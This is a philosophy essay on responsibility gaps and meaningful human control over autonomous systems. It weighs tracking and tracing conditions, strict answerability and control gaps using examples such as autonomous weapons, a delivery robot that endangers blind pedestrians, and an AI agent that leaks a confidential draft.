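Even a person with understanding, awareness and power may not control what a system does. For example, a commander might have a weapon that picks its targets at random within an area. She knows this, expects others to blame her for the results, and is free not to launch it. If she launches it, she is plainly responsible for doing so, like someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, even though nobody controls whom the weapon hits.

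The tracking condition excludes this weapon because its behaviour does not vary with anyone's reasons. To meet the condition, a weapon would have to, for example, detect children near a target and hold its fire if the commander's reasons require it. It could fail by mistaking the children for soldiers, or by recognising them and firing anyway.

Designers can improve tracking without improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot interact safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane. The robot company could keep its robots off pavements until they can recognise canes. Designers have to know about a weakness before they can work around it, so tracking often depends on the understanding that tracing requires.

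### Control over a wrongful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. The weapon does not respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to her own reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her plan. A rule requiring only meaningful human control would therefore permit her attack, so we need the laws of war to forbid it.

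This verdict is harder to defend if tracking means responding to good reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system should respond to normative reasons, the facts that favour an action, because people's motivating reasons can be mistaken. Theories of individual responsibility focus on whether people can respond to such facts, and Veluwenkamp thinks a theory of control over machines should also focus on normative reasons.

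But the facts count against the commander's attack. If tracking requires the weapon to respond to them, the weapon fails that condition, and the attack would have been outside meaningful human control even though she planned it and it went as she intended.

The solution is to ask what the commander and the weapon could do together. A murderer is responsible because he was able to respond to the reasons against killing, even though he ignored them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to people and machines as a combined system, in which the people can respond to reasons. The commander could have recognised that the attack was unlawful and left the weapon behind, so the combined system was able to respond to good reasons. This explanation again relies on her ability to refrain from using the weapon.

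Adding the tracking condition solves the engineer's problem only if the person whose reasons the robot tracks is also the person tracing leads to. If a deployer's bad reasons can count, as they do in the commander's case, the robot may track the director's wish for quick sales while tracing leads to the engineer. Both conditions would then hold, even though the engineer, who understood the danger, had no influence over it.

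### Whether there is a gap to close

Some kinds of blame do not require tracing. A landlord who never had his boiler serviced is to blame although he did not know about the danger, and a negligent company may be to blame in the same way. Some philosophers even argue that responsibility gaps are nothing to worry about. If they are right, this would remove one of the main reasons for requiring tracing.

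*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* separates two forms of this view. Some people doubt that such gaps exist, while others accept them but see little cause for concern. Daniel Tigard, who belongs to the first group, emphasises that we hold people responsible in several ways, so when one fails, others remain. Veluwenkamp also lists Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller among those who deny that technological gaps exist. However, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller accept some gaps in blame in their 2016 paper but deny that these are new or morally troubling.

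Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. They think we should accept the same when autonomous weapons fail, provided we reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person involved, and make the tolerated failure rate as low as is technologically feasible.

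Some invented figures show why the requirement about each person matters. Suppose a town has 100,000 sighted pedestrians and 1,000 blind ones, and we compare a year of deliveries by bicycle couriers with a year of deliveries by robots.

| | Sighted people injured | Blind people injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 100 (1 in 1,000) | 1 (1 in 1,000) | 101 |
| Robots | 20 (1 in 5,000) | 10 (1 in 100) | 30 |

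The robots prevent 71 injuries but make the pavements ten times as dangerous for blind people. Simpson and Müller could object to these robots, whereas someone who cared only about the total number of injuries could not. But nobody would think to count blind pedestrians separately unless they suspected that the robots might have trouble with them. Simpson and Müller's standard therefore seems to need a person who understands how the system fails.

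Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related criticism. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people disagree about whether similar standards can be set for artificial intelligence. A machine's behaviour may emerge from the work of manufacturers, programmers and users, none of whom has exclusive control. They also object to treating the tolerated failure rate as a technical matter. Experts may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect, while an informed outsider disagrees. Courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors, partly because a profession may be too conservative or protect its own interests.

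The comparison with bridges shows that it is sometimes acceptable to blame nobody for a harm, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree, but it does not show that tracing is unnecessary for control. We excuse bridge builders because somebody calculated the loads and inspected the structure, and we would not excuse a company if nobody there understood its bridge.

Meaningful human control would matter even if responsibility gaps did not exist. Veluwenkamp points out that we would still want the *right* person to have the control that responsibility requires. After the robot injures the blind man, there may be plenty of people to blame, but it would have been better if one of them had been able and willing to delay the release.

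### Volunteering to bear responsibility

Another proposal is to fill responsibility gaps by having someone voluntarily accept responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a "moral gambit", in which people who design or deploy such weapons hope the weapons will work as intended but also accept responsibility for unpredictable effects. They think this gambit is justifiable only for non-lethal weapons. In medicine, Nyholm and Lang argue that the relevant people should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms caused by opaque systems, even if they are not strictly blameworthy.

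One of Porter's cases shows what a volunteer could offer. An army launches a missile that uses machine learning to find and destroy a terrorist group's munitions factory in the mountains. It hits the factory and kills nobody, but debris contaminates the only source of clean water for a village below, endangering the lives of a hundred people until emergency aid arrives. Arguably, nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this.

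A general who had accepted responsibility beforehand would owe the villagers clean water, an explanation and probably an apology. People can take on such duties by agreeing to them, just as parents may promise to pay for whatever their children break. But if she was careful, her promise cannot make her guilty of carelessness. Punishing her would be unfair, as it would be to punish a parent for a window that a child broke at school.

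Volunteering can therefore create a duty to repair harm without tracing. But it cannot replace tracing as a basis for fair blame, and it may do nothing to prevent harm. If a general signs without learning how the missile works, the villagers are in as much danger as before. An army could even choose an officer who is close to retirement and has little to lose.

Volunteering to take responsibility is more useful when it changes what the volunteer does. A general who will have to face the villagers has a reason to ask about water supplies before the launch, and to refuse if nobody can answer. If she asks and understands the answers, she meets the tracing condition. She also comes closer than someone who only signs a form to "taking responsibility" in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, which involves seeing on good evidence that one is a fair target for others' reactions.

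### Answering without fault

Under Maximilian Kiener's theory of strict answerability, a person can be answerable for a harm without having volunteered to answer for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which he co-wrote, applies the theory to a researcher whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Suppose she wrote careful instructions and inspected the agent's work, but an unforeseeable interaction exposed a colleague's confidential draft. She is not at fault, but Kiener holds that she must still answer to the colleague because her role required her to guard against this type of harm.

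The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Answering means giving reasons. The researcher could justify what happened by showing that nothing went wrong, or admit that something did and offer an excuse. She could also show that the harm lay outside her role, or that her agent did not cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. Whether she must pay compensation is a separate question.

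The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks we are answerable for a harm only if it reflects our judgement, so that it makes sense to look back and revise how we decide. He thinks we must also have had a chance, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what we were doing. The researcher had no such chance, because nothing warned her that the draft was at risk.

Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The researcher could not respond to the danger as it arose, but she could take precautions against leaks in general, which is also a way of responding to the reasons against leaking a colleague's work. She had that opportunity every time she revised her instructions, and Kiener thinks this is enough to make her answerable.

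If he is right, someone can be answerable without having understood the particular danger. But his reply also limits answerability, because an opportunity to take precautions is of little use to someone who has no idea what kinds of harm to guard against. The researcher knew that the agent could send attachments, but if the provider had secretly added a feature that published her drafts, it would seem odd to say that she had an opportunity to prevent their publication. Strict answerability doesn't require fault, but it still seems to require that a person be in a position to understand the type of harm, which is the weaker half of the understanding requirement.

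A researcher who understands what the agent did can also give the colleague a better answer. The colleague is entitled to an answer even if the researcher cannot reconstruct what happened. "I don't know, and I'm sorry" may be the honest reply, but he can't learn from it whether the same thing will happen next week.

On this theory, several people can be fully answerable for one harm. The researcher may have to explain her instructions, and the provider may have to explain its software, but neither explanation makes the other party less answerable. The co-authors therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and think the problem of deciding the order in which people should answer is manageable. Injured people may still have trouble getting an answer if each company tells them to ask the other first.

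### From gaps in responsibility to gaps in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the whole debate has misidentified the problem. They restate the argument in a later paper. There, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed. They then argue that such a gap is impossible:

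1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

The argument works against the responsibility gap as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it, but not against Matthias's version, because a lack of control does not imply that blame is fitting. They would call many such cases accidents, and they accept that other conceptions of the gap can be useful.

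Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. People sometimes assume that every bad outcome calls for blame, or overlook indirect blame, as when the engineers who carelessly designed a self-driving car are nowhere near the crash. They also sometimes compare the machine with the wrong kind of agent. Sparrow points out that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom we would not blame either. This comparison also supports tracing, because if a young child fires a gun, we ask who left it within reach.

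They argue that we should worry about a *control gap*, which an agent has if it has less control than the moral control it should have or, in the case of a machine, imitate. They illustrate this with two drivers who each cause an accident. One is drunk, so he imposes an unacceptable risk on others from the moment he sets off. The other is sober and careful, but the sun shines in her eyes. Her accident may be just as terrible, but it falls within the risks we accept from drivers. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent, and we may tolerate less from a machine than from a human because we could have built the machine differently.

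A control gap is a problem even before anyone gets hurt. The delivery robot had one from the day of its release, whether or not it ever met a blind pedestrian. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who make a machine's operation possible have a duty to close such gaps. They name four ways to do so: moral agency for artificial agents, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control.

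*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating questions of knowledge from questions of control is useful because they have different remedies. For example, better records may show who approved the robot's release, but they will not make the robot give way to a blind man.

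Closing control gaps is a better aim than making sure there is always someone to blame, and tracing is only one of several ways to close them. The company could limit its robots to a slow walking pace and cover them in thick padding. This would protect blind pedestrians even if nobody discovered why the software misses canes, though someone would still have to know that the padding was thick enough.

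On this view, tracing also helps when designers, manufacturers and regulators share a duty. Each can easily leave it to the others, so it is useful to identify a person who knows about the gap and can close it. Tracing guides indirect blame too. If the director understood the engineer's warning and released the robot anyway, he is to blame for the injury even though he was miles away.

People sometimes give up control deliberately. According to van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, Ezio Di Nucci argues that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. A company may lose control over each turn a delivery robot makes but gain control over when parcels arrive. Anyone who claims that a system is under control should therefore say what they control and who bears the risk from the rest.

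### Which kinds of responsibility tracing can secure

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four and argue that designing for tracking and tracing can help with all of them. Tracing helps with some gaps much more than others.

| Gap | What is missing | What tracing contributes | What else people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame for a wrong | Shows who understood the danger | Proof of fault |
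| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to others | Someone who understands the system in general | An explanation from the right person |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision | Little, if only a contractor understands the system | An official with access to the system, and a forum that can question her |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Knowledge and a motive | Power, time and training |

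Tracing helps most with active responsibility, the only forward-looking kind of the four. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways it can be missing. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern, so she is unaware of her obligation. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors. Moral awareness would help the manager, but the soldiers already have it and need skill and some protection from that pressure.

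For culpability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect tracing to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. This is plausible if the person identified by tracing also has authority. But tracing cannot guarantee that someone is culpable, because a person who understands a system and uses it carefully may still cause harm. We should not want such a guarantee either. Victims may need another kind of help in these cases, and *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how people can make sense of what happened to them when nobody is justifiably to blame.

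The two kinds of accountability show the limits of requiring understanding from only "at least one" person. Suppose a doctor relies on an opaque program for a diagnosis, and only an engineer at the software company understands how it works. The system may meet the tracing condition, but the patient wants an explanation from the doctor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore say that tracing requires the *relevant* people to understand the system and their part in the decision. This is sensible, but it goes beyond the 2018 definition, which the engineer can satisfy alone.

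Public accountability requires still more, because citizens are entitled to answers from those who govern them. Governments often buy decision-making software from private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Even if a contractor's programmer fully understood such a system, a family that lost its benefits could not vote her out or summon her to a hearing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want public officials to remain able and motivated to understand the systems they use.

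Strict liability makes compensation easier to secure, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that it can distract from the other kinds of responsibility. A rich company may treat the payments as a business expense. The robot company, for example, might decide that compensating a few people for broken hips costs less than delaying a release. The law also does not usually punish risky behaviour that happens to harm nobody.

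### Finding responsible people or creating them

Much of the theory describes tracing as something closer to choosing who will be responsible, although the word suggests finding someone who already is. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, people who meet the tracing condition are suitable to be *designated* as controllers and therefore to bear responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that whether someone is in control depends partly on their position within a system of duties, which they want to design along with the machine.

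The moral awareness requirement risks circularity because it refers to legitimate reactions, which depend on a person's role, and the company assigns the roles. The company could write "responsible for all collisions" into the remote operator's contract and then cite her role as proof that blaming her is legitimate.

The account avoids circularity because a role needs more than a contract to be fair. The operator must have agreed to it freely and have the authority and ability to carry it out. Someone outside the company can check whether these conditions hold. A job description that requires her to watch 40 robots at once does not make her able to do so.

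Hiring a lifeguard also involves both finding and creating a responsible person. A town creates one when it trains a strong swimmer, gives her a clear view of the beach and tells her which stretch is hers. If it gives the job to someone who cannot swim, it has only created someone to blame after an accident.

Before the next release, the robot company can appoint the engineer as head of safety, let her delay the launch, and make sure she knows what she will have to answer for. Appointing her after an accident would not make her responsible for it. Investigators would then have to find out who knew about the canes, who could have acted, and who should have asked. If nobody was in a position to prevent the injury, they should say so and ask who decided to run the company that way.
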